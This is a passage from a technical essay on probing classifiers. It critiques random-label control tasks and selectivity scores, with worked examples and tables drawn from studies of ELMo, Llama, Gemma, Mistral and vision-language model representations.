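The central weakness, which none of these four objections quite captures, is that control accuracy measures a probe's capacity to memorize. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, describes the core worry as a probe exploiting the correlation between a word's identity and its typical label. The control task removes that correlation, so control accuracy can't show whether the probe exploited it in the real task.

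A probe with enough capacity to memorize the real labels may not have done so, because a pattern that covers thousands of words may be much easier to learn than thousands of separate entries. Hewitt and Liang found some evidence of this when they cut the number of training sentences. Selectivity on part-of-speech tagging rose with little loss of accuracy on the real task, which suggests that the real task needs fewer examples than the random one.

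A probe with less capacity may have used all of it. A few very common words make up a large part of any text, so the linear probe can label many tokens correctly by storing labels for a modest number of words. It could therefore still be memorizing a lot on the real task, despite its selectivity of 26 points.

A more direct test is to try the probe on cases where memorizing gives the wrong answer. For example, "blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". If it is usually an adjective in the training text, a probe that stores one tag per word will get the second sentence wrong.

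1. Count the tags of each word type in the probe's training text and note the commonest.
2. In the test text, keep only the tokens whose word occurred in training and whose correct tag is not the commonest one for that word.
3. Report the probe's accuracy on these tokens, and how many of its wrong answers are the word's usual tag.

A probe that had only memorized each word's usual tag would be wrong on every token where that tag is wrong. Published figures give a rough lower bound on how often the ELMo probes are right on such tokens. The table of usual tags is wrong on about 7.7 percent of *Wall Street Journal* tokens, and the hidden-layer probe is wrong on 2.7 percent. Even if all of the probe's errors fell on tokens that the table gets wrong, the probe would still be right on about 65 percent of those tokens. The same calculation gives about 63 percent for the linear probe. The bound is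 approximate because the figures come from different samples of the newspaper and the table's errors include some unfamiliar words, but it is far enough from zero to rule out that either probe merely stored one tag per word.

If the measured accuracy were near zero, the probe would be answering by word type. The probe could have learned that association in training, or the network might already have encoded that "blind" is typically an adjective. Testing the probe on words absent from its training text can help separate those cases. High accuracy would mean that the probe relies on something in the vector that changes with the sentence. This could be the part of speech, computed by the network, or a trace of the preceding "can", from which the probe infers a verb. An intermediate score is harder to interpret without examining the errors. If nearly all of the wrong answers are the word's usual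 tag, stored labels are probably overriding the context.

Accuracy on this check will probably fall below 100 percent. *A Flexible POS tagger* reports that the *Wall Street Journal* corpus contains mistagged words in both training and test text. A mistagged token will often have an unusual tag for its word, so the check will select a disproportionate share of the annotators' mistakes. The same paper reports 92.98 percent accuracy on ambiguous words for its best configuration, against 97.45 percent overall. Tagging ambiguous words is easier than this check, because they include all the tokens with their usual tag, such as the 330 adverbial uses of "once".

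The check also can't detect memorization on more than nine tokens in ten. The stored tag and the correct tag are the same for these tokens, so no accuracy score can show whether the probe relied on the stored tag.

### What a random word label leaves uncontrolled

Random labels remove every pattern in the task except the link between a word and its own label. On the real task, the probe can also use the other patterns, and any accuracy it gains from them raises selectivity even if the network did not supply the property.

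Spelling is the plainest shortcut. ELMo builds its word vectors from characters, so a probe may detect the ending "-ly" and learn from the labels that such words are usually adverbs. A probe can also use neighboring words, since Zhang and Bowman's probes could identify a nearby word from the current word's vector. Or it may detect a property that accompanies the one under study. Capital letters accompany proper nouns, for example, so a probe that detects capitalization will look like one that detects proper nouns. The random labels are unrelated to these shortcuts, so using one raises real accuracy without changing control accuracy.

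When a probe classifies whole texts, the main worry is that it relies on their topic and wording. *Excess Separability* (2026) examines whether activations reveal that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. If the two sets of questions that the probe has to separate differ in subject or style, it can separate them without detecting any trace of training. The study therefore requires two controls, a random-label task and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the sets. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probes models as they read short scenarios about people, also shuffles the labels and trains a classifier only on the sequences of three to five characters in each scenario. If that classifier matched the probe, surface features of the text would be enough to explain the probe's score.

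Other studies rely on random labels to rule out surface correlations. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) shuffles its labels and takes strong selectivity as evidence that models capture "information rather than surface correlations". But shuffling the labels also breaks the surface correlations, so a classifier that only looked for the word "why" could do much better on real question types than on shuffled ones. Barez and colleagues say that low selectivity leaves open whether a probe exploited spurious features, but high selectivity leaves this open too. A control tests only for the shortcut its designer had in mind, which is why *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* assigns its random labels to positions.

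### An apparent success with object colors

Random labels can still expose a bad result. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives an example involving function vectors. A function vector is a direction in a model's activations, computed from prompts that demonstrate a task. Adding it to the activations can make the model do the task without demonstrations. Nadaf tried 12 tasks on six models. In ten of the 72 combinations, the function vector worked even though Nadaf could not decode the answer by applying the model's own output layer to the activations at intermediate layers. Nadaf then trained a probe with 1,024 hidden units to see whether the answers were there in a less accessible form.

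One task was to name the color of an object, with 85 objects and eight wordings of the prompt. The probe was trained on four-fifths of the objects and tested on the rest. It succeeded if the right color was among its ten highest-ranked answers, which happened at least 82 percent of the time in every model.

For the control, Nadaf gave each object a random label from the task's set of colors, kept that label across all eight wordings, and trained an identical probe. The last column in this table is 100 minus control accuracy, which is the selectivity of a probe that gets every real label right.

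| Model | Real colors (%) | Random colors (%) | Highest possible selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 82.4 | 88.2 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 88.2 | 95.6 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 88.2 | 96.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 88.2 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 86.8 | 94.1 | 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 88.2 | 98.5 | 1.5 |

The probe did at least as well on random colors as on real ones in all six models, so its apparent success was not meaningful. Nadaf accepted a result only if the probe was right at least 10 percent of the time and selectivity was at least 5 points. The selectivity requirement lowered the study's main count, the number of puzzling combinations readable by the probe, from nine of ten to five. Some results did pass the control. When the task was to name a word's category, the probe on the instruction-tuned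 Gemma scored 94.1 percent on real labels and 16.9 percent on random ones.

However, the high control scores do not come from memorizing objects, because none of the test objects occurred in training and an unfamiliar object's random color cannot be predicted from the colors of other objects. The task has only about eight colors and the probe gets ten guesses, so a probe that lists the common colors every time will nearly always include the right one. Nadaf recognizes this shortcut. Counting how often the ten most common training labels include the answer would have revealed it without a second probe.

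Wang and colleagues found the opposite effect when they used different word sequences for training and testing in some of their tasks. They scored those tasks by *R*², which is zero for a probe that always predicts the average of the test values and negative for one that does worse. The control probe could not predict labels for unfamiliar sequences and scored below zero, so selectivity was higher than the real score. In both studies, the control score on unfamiliar items depended on the scoring rule and the spread of the labels, and did not measure memorization.

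The scores can't support Nadaf's further conclusion that none of the decoders could recover anything specific to the object on this task. The test set has only 17 objects, so a gap of 5.9 points amounts to a single object. In three of the six models, control accuracy was so high that even a perfect probe could not have beaten it by the required 5 points. Scoring only the probe's top prediction would have left room to detect whether it could recover the colors.

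## Defining a control when the property does not belong to a word type

The fourth premise is that researchers can build a suitable control for whatever property they study. If the property isn't a label on a word, they first have to decide what to attach the random labels to. The part-of-speech control works because words from the training text recur in the test text. Nadaf's control could not measure memorization because every test object was new to the probe.

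### Three rules for dependency edges

Hewitt and Liang faced this problem in their second task, predicting dependency edges. In a dependency tree, every word except the root points to one other word, called its head. In "Dogs chase the cat", both "dogs" and "cat" point to "chase", and "the" points to "cat". The probe receives the vectors for the whole sentence and predicts the position of a given word's head.

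The possible answers are therefore positions in the sentence, and their number depends on its length. A control that always assigned "dogs" to position 9 would fail in a five-token sentence, which has no position 9. Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assigned each word type one of three equally likely rules: attach to itself, to the first token, or to the last token. Each rule gives a definite answer in a sentence of any length.

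| Token | Position | Real head | Rule drawn for this word | Control answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 2 (chase) | Last token | 5 |
| the | 3 | 4 (cat) | First token | 1 |
| cat | 4 | 2 (chase) | Itself | 4 |
| . | 5 | 2 (chase) | Last token | 5 |

"Chase" is missing from the table because it is the root, which Hewitt and Liang leave out of the evaluation. The control answers don't form a tree, but this doesn't matter because each edge is scored separately.

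The rules meet both of Hewitt and Liang's requirements, since a word's type determines its rule and each type's rule is drawn independently at random. Many other rules would also meet them, such as "attach to the previous token" with an exception for the start of the sentence. The only reason Hewitt and Liang give for choosing their three rules is that these don't depend on sentence length. The choice of rules affects the score in at least three ways.

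Two of the control's three rules give answers that are almost never right in the real task. One rule makes a word its own head, which never happens in real parses. The other picks the last token, which in a newspaper sentence is usually a full stop, and a full stop is rarely the head of anything. The part-of-speech control resembles its real task more closely, because common tags stay common.

As in tagging, the probe has to recognize the word and memorize its rule, but here it must also find the first or last token. The simplest of Hewitt and Liang's edge probes is bilinear. It scores a possible head by multiplying that token's vector, a learned matrix and the word's own vector, so it can apply the "first token" rule only if the vectors of first tokens have something in common. Low control accuracy could therefore mean that the probe memorizes poorly or that the vectors don't mark the start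 of a sentence.

Finally, the edge control gives the probe less to memorize. Storing one of three equally likely rules takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per word. A random part-of-speech tag takes more, because even the most common tag covers far less than a third of the tokens. A point of selectivity on edges is therefore not equivalent to a point on tags. The edge control is easy to learn, since a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random rules than on the real edges.

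A probe that solved the real task by memorizing would probably learn that "the" attaches to a word shortly to its right, along with similar patterns for other words. A control task could imitate this more closely by assigning each word type a random direction and distance, sampled at the frequencies found in real trees. But the probe would then need to find the token at that distance, which again depends on what the vectors contain about position.

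Wang and colleagues sort words into nine classes by the direction and distance of the head, and the probe predicts the class instead of pointing to the head. The control can then give each word type a random class, as in tagging. Some classes cover a range of distances, though, so a correct answer doesn't always identify the head.

### Deciding which items share a label

Belinkov has expressed doubt about extending control tasks to whole sentences. The difficulty is that a random label for a sentence usually applies to that sentence alone, whereas every token of a word such as "back" gets the same random label.

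A researcher can still put sentences into groups and give each group one random label. The control label for item *x* is then *C*(*g*(*x*)), where *g*(*x*) is the item's group and *C* gives each group its random label. In Hewitt and Liang's version, *g*(*x*) is the word type. A probe can beat chance only by recognizing an item's group and remembering that group's label, so the choice of groups determines which shortcut the control tests.

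Suppose the property is whether a film review is positive. A control task could give all reviews of the same film one random label, and control accuracy would then measure how well the probe can recognize films and memorize a label for each. A sentiment probe could realistically use this shortcut, because most reviews of a good film are positive. But the researcher could also group the reviews by reviewer, length or opening word. Each grouping tests a different shortcut, and a probe could be selective under one grouping but not another. Since no grouping is neutral, a sentiment probe has no single selectivity score.

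Even word-level properties sometimes require a decision of this kind. The Latin form "puellae" ("girl") has a case, a number and a gender. If the control draws each feature separately for every word type, it will produce combinations that no Latin word has, such as a past-tense dative, and a probe that learned which features go together would be at a disadvantage. The control can avoid this by drawing one complete set of features per word type from the sets that occur in the real data. This does not solve the ambiguity problem, because "puellae" can be genitive singular, dative singular or nominative plural, depending on the sentence, but the control gives it only one random set.

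### One label per input

The extreme choice is to give every input its own random label. If the test inputs are new, the result follows without an experiment:

1. The researcher draws each test label separately from the training labels, so the training labels contain no information about it.
2. The draw ignores the vectors, so they contain no information about it either.
3. Whatever the probe answers for a test input, it is right with the probability of that label in the draw. If the probe answers *y* with frequency *p*(*y*), and the draw produces *y* with probability *q*(*y*), the expected accuracy is Σ*ᵧ* *p*(*y*)*q*(*y*).
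4. This sum can't exceed the largest *q*(*y*), which is what a probe gets by always giving the most common answer.

This calculation does not depend on the size of the probe, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance and does not measure memorization. If control accuracy differs from chance, the cause is sampling noise or an error, such as test inputs that also occur in the training set. The control can legitimately be used to detect such errors, but that is different from testing for memorization.

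The definition by Barez and colleagues omits word types, so following it produces this control. Belinkov's formal summary likewise describes Hewitt and Liang as randomizing the labels of the probing dataset, although he adds that their tasks evaluate memorization of word types. Scoring the probe on its own training set, as in *Pareto Probing*, would make the control somewhat meaningful again, because a probe needs capacity to fit arbitrary training labels.

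### Random answers to 191 questions

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, used a control of this kind on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They trained five variants of one model to produce a few intermediate vectors, called latents, before answering. To find where in this process the correct answer becomes readable, they used one linear probe to predict the correct letter (A, B, C or D) from the vector the model uses to produce its answer, and another to predict it from the last latent.

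For the control, Zhang and colleagues gave each of 191 questions a fixed random letter and repeated the training. They scored the probes by cross-validation, testing each question with a probe trained only on other questions. No amount of capacity could let a probe predict these held-out letters better than chance, yet they write that above-chance accuracy on this control would reflect the probe's capacity.

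They report selectivity above 25 points at the answer vector for all five variants and below 10 points at the latent. These figures fit poorly with a control accuracy of 25 percent, which is chance. One variant's probe scored 41.9 percent at the latent, so its selectivity can be below 10 points only if control accuracy was above 31.9 percent. With 191 questions, that is more than two standard errors above chance. They don't report the control accuracies, so readers can't check this.

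The random letters were also drawn with equal probability, although the real answers were unevenly distributed. A was correct for 71 questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23. A probe that ignores the vector and always answers A scores 37.2 percent on the real task and about 25 percent on the control, a selectivity of 12 points. Drawing the random letters according to the real frequencies, as Hewitt and Liang did with tags, would have removed this difference.

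Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on the average of the model's vectors for the question's words. The table compares the probe on the answer vector with three baselines. The first column of differences is the selectivity the control should give on average.

| Variant | Answer vector (%) | Above 25% | Above always answering A | Above question words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 69.1 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 14.7 |
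| N-LVR | 66.0 | 41.0 | 28.8 | 8.5 |
| D-LVR | 64.9 | 39.9 | 27.7 | 2.7 |
| P-LVR-2 | 50.2 | 25.2 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| P-LVR-3 | 48.7 | 23.7 | 11.5 | 4.8 |

The probe's advantage is much smaller against a better baseline. For three of the variants, its advantage over the question words is under 5 points, which is about the size of the uncertainty in the scores. The question vectors may also contain information from the image, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. But unlike the random letters, it tests a shortcut that a probe might take.

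The better baselines support one of Zhang and colleagues' conclusions, that the latents contain little information about the answer. Four of the five probes at the latent scored below 37.2 percent, which is worse than always answering A.

### Shuffling whole sequences of labels

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, studied small networks that have to keep track of something as they read a sequence. In one task they track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, in another how deeply the current bracket is nested, and in a third the result of applying a series of permutations. Every position has a correct answer, so each sequence has a series of labels, which Jiang calls a trajectory.

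His control swaps these trajectories between sequences, so sequence 1 might get all the labels of sequence 57, in their original order. This preserves how labels follow one another and how common each label is at each position, but breaks the connection between the labels and the input. Jiang also kept all positions of a sequence together, in either the training data or the test data.

Control accuracy almost exactly matched the accuracy of the best guess from position alone. For nesting depth, for example, that guess is right 24.23 percent of the time, and the average control accuracies ranged from 24.15 to 24.32 percent. The probes on the real labels reached 100 percent. Control accuracy did not differ between layers.

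This is the limiting case again, except that the probe can guess from position. The group is the whole sequence, and every test sequence is new, so a probe can't use a stored trajectory. But positions recur, and nesting depth isn't equally distributed over them, since every sequence starts at a shallow depth. The results show that guessing from position helps little, and Jiang could have calculated the same control score by counting the labels at each position. The control can't show how much a probe can memorize, and its scores should be flat across layers, as they were, whatever the layers contain.

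A flat control score also does not rule out other shortcuts. As Jiang notes, nesting depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can compute it from any vector that contains those two counts. Swapping the trajectories also breaks the link between the counts and the labels, so the control score would stay at its baseline however heavily the probe relied on counting.

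Jiang handles a related task more convincingly. The probe has to identify which of two types the innermost open bracket is, just after another bracket has closed. Jiang first measured how well simple clues predict the answer. The current token and the position score 49.6 and 49.9 percent, where chance is 50, but the counts of the brackets so far score 75.5 percent. He then built a test set from cases that match in these counts and in their last four tokens, so that the counts and the last four tokens score exactly 50 percent, even together.

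On this set, a probe on the third of four layers scored 96.1 percent for Transformers trained on the type of the open bracket and 54.3 percent for those trained on nesting depth. The result rules out specific shortcuts because Jiang identified and removed them from the test, which took much more work than shuffling labels.

### Two controls for position

*Chain-of-thought* prompting makes a language model write out its reasoning before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* takes the vector at each step of this reasoning and inserts it into a second run, in which the same model must answer immediately. The vector counts as "recovering" if the second run gives the correct answer and as "failed" otherwise. A linear probe is trained to predict which label applies.

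Early vectors recover the answer more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by working out how far along the chain a vector comes from. The paper uses two controls for this:

- The origin control gives every position one random label, which all the vectors at that position share. Recovering and failed labels are as common overall as in the real data.
- The within-position control takes the real labels at each position and shuffles them among the vectors there. If 30 percent of the vectors at position 12 were recovering, 30 percent still are, but at random.

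Positions recur in every chain, so a probe can learn both controls from some questions and apply them to new ones, which it can't do with the controls that have one label per question. The scores below, averaged over 25 reasoning tasks, give the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering vector above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
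|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The origin control measures how well a probe could use position if arbitrary labels were attached to it, which makes it the counterpart of Hewitt and Liang's random tags. The within-position control measures how much position helps a probe given the real success rates.

The difference is large on some tasks, such as one in which the model tracks three objects as people swap them. Qwen's probe scores 0.802 on the real labels. Its selectivity is 0.091 against the origin control and 0.270 against the other, which implies control scores of 0.711 and 0.532. The probe can evidently recover position very well, but position does little to predict which vectors succeed. Someone who saw only the selectivity of 0.091 would seriously underestimate the probe.

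The order is reversed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Llama's control scores are 0.554 for the origin control and 0.574 for the within-position control. This is probably because real success rates change gradually along the chain. A linear probe learns a gradual trend more easily than hundreds of arbitrary labels, so the origin control can underestimate the shortcut as well as overestimate it.

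Researchers could apply the within-position design to words by shuffling the real tags among the tokens of each word type. "Once" would keep its 330 adverb tags and 77 preposition or conjunction tags, but they would be assigned to its occurrences at random. This would answer Pimentel and colleagues' objection that random tags remove ambiguity, and a table of each word's usual tag would score about the same on the real and control tasks. However, words with only one tag would keep their correct labels, so a probe could do well on the control by reading parts of speech encoded by the network. The difference in accuracy would show how much the probe gains from context, but not whether each word's usual tag came from the network or the probe.

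Neither control accounts for question difficulty. Some questions may have many recovering vectors because the model can almost answer them already, and a probe that detects easy questions would outperform both controls. The study tests on new questions, so such a probe couldn't have memorized them, but it also wouldn't be distinguishing one step of a chain from another. Shuffling the labels within each chain would test for this, since it preserves each question's success rate but randomizes which steps are labeled successful.

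### Why selectivity can exceed 1

Wang and colleagues followed Hewitt and Liang's recipe for twelve properties, and the choice of group distorted the scores in two opposite ways.

Five of the properties are statistics about words and short word sequences, such as how probable a word is given the two before it. The control gives each word or sequence a random value drawn from the real values. For these five properties, the researchers split the data so that the test sequences were new to the probe, and the control's *R*² fell below zero.

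With accuracy, the control would have stayed at chance, but *R*² works differently. Let *y* be the random value of a test sequence, measured from the average, with variance σ². Let *ŷ* be the control probe's prediction. Since *y* is unrelated to *ŷ*, the average squared error is σ² + E[*ŷ*²], and so

*R*² = 1 − (σ² + E[*ŷ*²]) / σ² = −E[*ŷ*²] / σ².

A probe that has fitted the random training values will also make varied predictions for the new sequences, and every departure from the average adds to its error. If the standard deviation of its predictions is half that of the true values, it scores −0.25. Subtracting this negative score raises selectivity by 0.25.

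Wang and colleagues report selectivity above 1 on some of these tasks, although *R*² itself can't exceed 1. Their best real score at the end of training is 0.89, for the probability of single words. For selectivity to exceed 1 with that score, the control score must be below −0.11, which requires predictions that vary only about a third as much as the true values.

The correction therefore has the wrong sign. A control probe that fits its random training values more closely does worse on new sequences, which makes the real probe appear more selective. Reporting the real probe's *R*² alone would be better, since the split already prevents the probe from using memorized sequences.

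The split still allows another kind of memorization. Every word in the two- and three-word test sequences also occurs in the training set, so a probe could store a typical value for each word and combine these values. This would help because a rare word is usually improbable after any other word. A control that gave each word a random value, whatever precedes it, would test for this, but the current control groups by sequence.

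### Why selectivity can stay below zero

The subtraction can also distort selectivity in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity in both of their models for a word's distance from its head and its depth in the tree. Here the groups are word types, which do recur in the test set.

Suppose a noun occurs at depth 1 in 40 percent of its uses, at depth 2 in 35 percent and at depth 3 in 25 percent. A probe that memorizes the most common depth is right 40 percent of the time. The control assigns the noun one random depth for all its uses, so a probe that memorizes that depth is right every time. If all words were like this one, a probe that only memorized would have a selectivity of −60 points.

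A probe that uses context might get 70 percent of the real depths right but score 90 percent on the control because the vectors identify words clearly. Its selectivity would be −20 points, yet it would beat the memorizer by 30 points on the real task, and that gain must come from information other than the word's type. In general, selectivity is negative whenever the word is easier to recognize from the vectors than the property is. This can happen even when the network is perfectly informative and the probe memorizes nothing.

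Wang and colleagues do not report persistent negative selectivity for a third dependency property, the type of grammatical relation between a word and its head. This fits the explanation, because the relation type depends much more on the word itself. For example, "the" is nearly always a determiner, wherever its noun is.

Wang and colleagues also give an example in which a direct baseline is easier to interpret than a control. A probe reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "the keys to the cabinet", and predicts whether the coming verb will be singular or plural. In every sentence, at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. The control assigns random labels according to the last token before the verb, here "cabinet". They also trained a classifier on that token alone with the real labels. It was right 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 66.9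 percent for always giving the more common answer.

The last token is a strong clue, perhaps because a singular noun in that position often accompanies a plural subject in these sentences. The probe on the smaller of the two models reached about 93 percent, about 8 points above the shortcut. Finding this difference required no random labels.

### Questions to ask of a proposed control

- Which items share a random label, and would recognizing that group help on the real task? If it wouldn't, the control tests a shortcut that no probe would take.
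- Do the same groups occur in the training and test sets? If they don't, the researcher should report accuracy next to the best constant guess and make no claim about memorization.
- What does a probe that ignores its input score on each task? Any difference between the two scores goes directly into selectivity.
- How well would a table of each group's most common *real* label do? If it scores far below the control accuracy, subtracting the control removes more than memorization could have added.
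- Does the control require anything else of the probe or the vectors, such as finding the first token of a sentence? If so, a low control score may have nothing to do with memory.

Researchers can answer most of these by counting labels and groups in the two sets before they train a probe.

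## How selectivity changes with the probe's settings

Even with a well-chosen control, the score depends on the probe's general form and on settings such as the number of hidden units and how strongly training discourages large weights. Results for dependency edges and parts of speech show when these settings undermine the third premise, that selectivity is comparable across probes and layers.

### Three dependency probes with three sets of settings

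Hewitt and Liang trained three kinds of probe on ELMo's first layer to predict each word's head. They began with default settings of 1,000 hidden units and no restraint on the weights. Then they added dropout, which sets a random 40 percent of a probe's inputs and hidden values to zero at each training step. Finally, they picked settings by hand, guided by selectivity.

| Settings | Probe | Real heads (%) | Random rules (%) | Selectivity (points) |
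|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Default | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Default | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Dropout | Bilinear | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Dropout | One hidden layer | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Dropout | Two hidden layers | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Hand-picked | Bilinear | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Hand-picked | One hidden layer | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
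| Hand-picked | Two hidden layers | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The bilinear probe is the most selective each time, though its lead over the next probe ranges from 1.7 to 15.4 points. The probe with two hidden layers is 2.6 points more selective than the probe with one under the default settings, but 3.2 points less selective under the hand-picked settings. So these figures don't show whether adding a second hidden layer makes a dependency probe more or less selective.

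The hand-picked settings also constrain the two probes in different ways. According to the table's caption, the probe with one hidden layer used weight decay (a penalty on large weights), while the probe with two used narrower layers of 50 units. Control accuracy fell by 8.7 points for the one-layer probe and 2.2 points for the two-layer probe. But the paper's main text says that both used weight decay, so it isn't certain which settings produced the reversal.

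In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues distinguish between limiting what a probe can represent, as narrower layers do, and making some solutions more likely than others, as a penalty does. They describe selectivity as an estimate of a probe family's capacity under one specific choice of settings. On that description, one selectivity figure cannot represent all probes with one hidden layer.

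Hewitt and Liang's text misstates two results from their table. They give the bilinear probe's selectivity as 16.7 in a passage about probes with "no regularization", but in the table that figure is for the probe with dropout, and the default is 6.6. Readers who rely on the text will think that the bilinear probe's default selectivity is 17.4 points higher than that of the probe with one hidden layer, when the difference is 7.3. Hewitt and Liang also claim that the hand-picked settings gave considerably higher selectivity than dropout in all cases, but for the bilinear probe those settings gave 7.9, less than half of the 16.7 with dropout.

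With default settings, the probe with one hidden layer beats the bilinear probe by 3.3 points on real heads, but with hand-picked settings it loses by half a point. Hewitt and Liang conclude that multilayer probes remain the most accurate on this task even when tuned for selectivity, but this is true only of the probe with two hidden layers.

### Two layers of ELMo, ranked by dependency edges

Hewitt and Liang also compared representations on this task, using default settings throughout.

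| Representation | Bilinear: real heads (%) | Bilinear: selectivity | One hidden layer: real heads (%) | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 79.9 | −4.3 | 86.5 | −9.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 89.7 | 6.7 | 92.5 | −1.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 84.5 | 6.2 | 89.5 | 1.4 |

Layer 1 is more selective than layer 2 with the bilinear probe but less selective with the other probe. Hewitt and Liang nevertheless write that layer 2's higher selectivity is "consistent across all probes" for both dependency edges and parts of speech.

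However, the bilinear probe's half-point difference is too small to establish that its selectivity is higher on layer 1. Both probes also appear in the earlier table, on the same layer and with the same default settings, and their selectivities differ between the tables by 0.1 and 0.3 points. The safest reading is that the bilinear probe is about equally selective on the two layers, while the probe with one hidden layer is 2.4 points more selective on layer 2. Both probes are least selective on the untrained baseline.

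Subtracting selectivity from accuracy on real heads gives the control accuracies, which show why the two probes disagree about which layer is more selective. Moving from layer 1 to layer 2 lowers the bilinear probe's accuracy by 5.2 points on real heads and 4.7 on random rules, so its selectivity falls by only 0.5 points. The other probe's accuracy falls by 3.0 points on real heads and 5.4 on random rules, so its selectivity rises by 2.4 points even though it predicts real heads less accurately from layer 2.

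### Ten part-of-speech probes

Voita and Titov provide a more systematic test. They trained probes with one and two hidden layers at five widths each, on three layers of ELMo, and published accuracy on the real and random tags. They didn't calculate selectivity, but subtraction gives it in points:

| Hidden units | One hidden layer: layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Two hidden layers: layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
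|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −3.1 | 5.0 | 10.3 | −2.6 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 500 | −3.6 | 5.9 | 10.7 | −2.7 | 5.7 | 10.6 |
| 250 | −3.0 | 7.6 | 12.9 | −2.5 | 7.4 | 11.9 |
| 100 | −1.6 | 11.2 | 17.1 | −1.8 | 10.7 | 16.3 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 0.6 | 14.9 | 20.8 |

In all ten settings, layer 2 is the most selective and layer 0 the least. A researcher who uses the same probe for all three layers will therefore get this ranking whichever of these probes they choose.

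Selectivity scores vary a great deal with the probe's settings. Layer 1's selectivity triples between the largest and smallest probes with one hidden layer. Layer 0's is negative in eight settings and positive in two, so even its sign depends on the settings. Layer 2 is more selective than layer 1 by anywhere from 2.3 to 6.6 points, so the size of the difference can't be stated without naming the probe.

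Comparing selectivity scores from papers that use different probe settings can reverse which layer scores higher. Suppose one paper reports layer 1 using a probe with two hidden layers of 50 units, and another reports layer 2 using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000. The scores are 14.9 and 7.9, so layer 1 appears much more selective. Of the 90 ways to pair one of the ten settings for layer 1 with a different setting for layer 2, layer 1 is more selective in 19, and the layers tie in one.

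Belinkov reports that a few studies found the same ranking of representations with simple and complex probes, but adds that selectivity may flip the ranking. In Voita and Titov's results, changing the measure from accuracy to selectivity flips it. Layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity in every setting.

Accuracy also has a weakness, because the margins between layers are tiny. Voita and Titov retrained their default probe with different random seeds, which set its starting weights. With one seed, it scored 97.48 percent on layer 1 and 97.31 percent on layer 2. With another, it scored 97.38 and 97.48 percent, so the order of the layers reversed although no setting had changed. Shifts this small in accuracy on the real tags could not reverse the order by selectivity, because the layers' selectivity differs by 2.3 points for the same probe.

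### Why the difference is so sensitive

Selectivity is a difference between two accuracies that respond very differently to the size of the probe. On layer 1, real accuracy stays between 97.5 and 97.8 percent in all ten settings, while control accuracy ranges from 82.0 to 92.7 percent. Selectivity on this layer is therefore close to

97.6 − control accuracy,

and nearly all of its variation comes from the random tags. Even a small probe can learn the patterns in the real tags, which leaves a larger one little room to improve, whereas every extra word a probe can store raises its score on the random tags.

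Large probes come close to the ceiling on control accuracy, which reduces the differences between layers. Control accuracy on the model's layers 1 and 2 differs by 2.5 points when the probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and by 6.5 points with 50 units. A large probe can learn most of the random tags from either layer, whereas a small one is more affected by how hard the words are to identify. The same difference between two layers therefore produces a smaller gap in selectivity when the probe is large.

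Some settings move control accuracy in opposite directions for different probes. On part-of-speech tagging, dropout lowers the linear probe's control accuracy from 71.2 to 67.3 percent but raises that of the probe with one hidden layer from 92.8 to 93.4 percent. This is likely because control accuracy is measured on held-out text, where a probe has to recognize familiar words in new sentences, which give them slightly different vectors. Dropout makes a large probe less likely to fit the details of individual training tokens, which may make it better at memorizing word types.

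Probes have more room to improve on dependency edge prediction than on part-of-speech tagging. Their accuracy on the real task ranges from 89.0 to 94.7 percent in Hewitt and Liang's first table, so changing a setting can move both real-task and control-task accuracy by several points. This is probably why rankings reverse more readily for dependency edges.

### Choosing a probe by its selectivity

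Hewitt and Liang tried to make probes more selective by limiting their width (or the equivalent for linear probes), training examples and training steps, and by adding dropout and weight decay. Narrower layers worked particularly well for part-of-speech tagging. Reducing one hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The two probes read the same vectors, so those 12 extra points can't be a finding about ELMo. As long as real accuracy stays flat, maximizing selectivity is the same as minimizing control accuracy, and the easiest way to do that is to keep shrinking the probe. Among Voita and Titov's ten settings, the most selective for every ELMo layer is one hidden layer of 50 units, the smallest probe they tried. An even smaller probe would probably have been more selective. A tuned selectivity score therefore depends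 partly on the range of probe sizes the researcher tried.

Selectivity also depends on how much accuracy the researcher was willing to lose. Hewitt and Liang wanted both high accuracy and high selectivity, and they weighed one against the other by hand. With the settings they picked, the bilinear probe is 0.6 points more accurate than with dropout and 8.8 points less selective. Someone who cared more about selectivity would have chosen dropout and reported a selectivity score more than twice as high.

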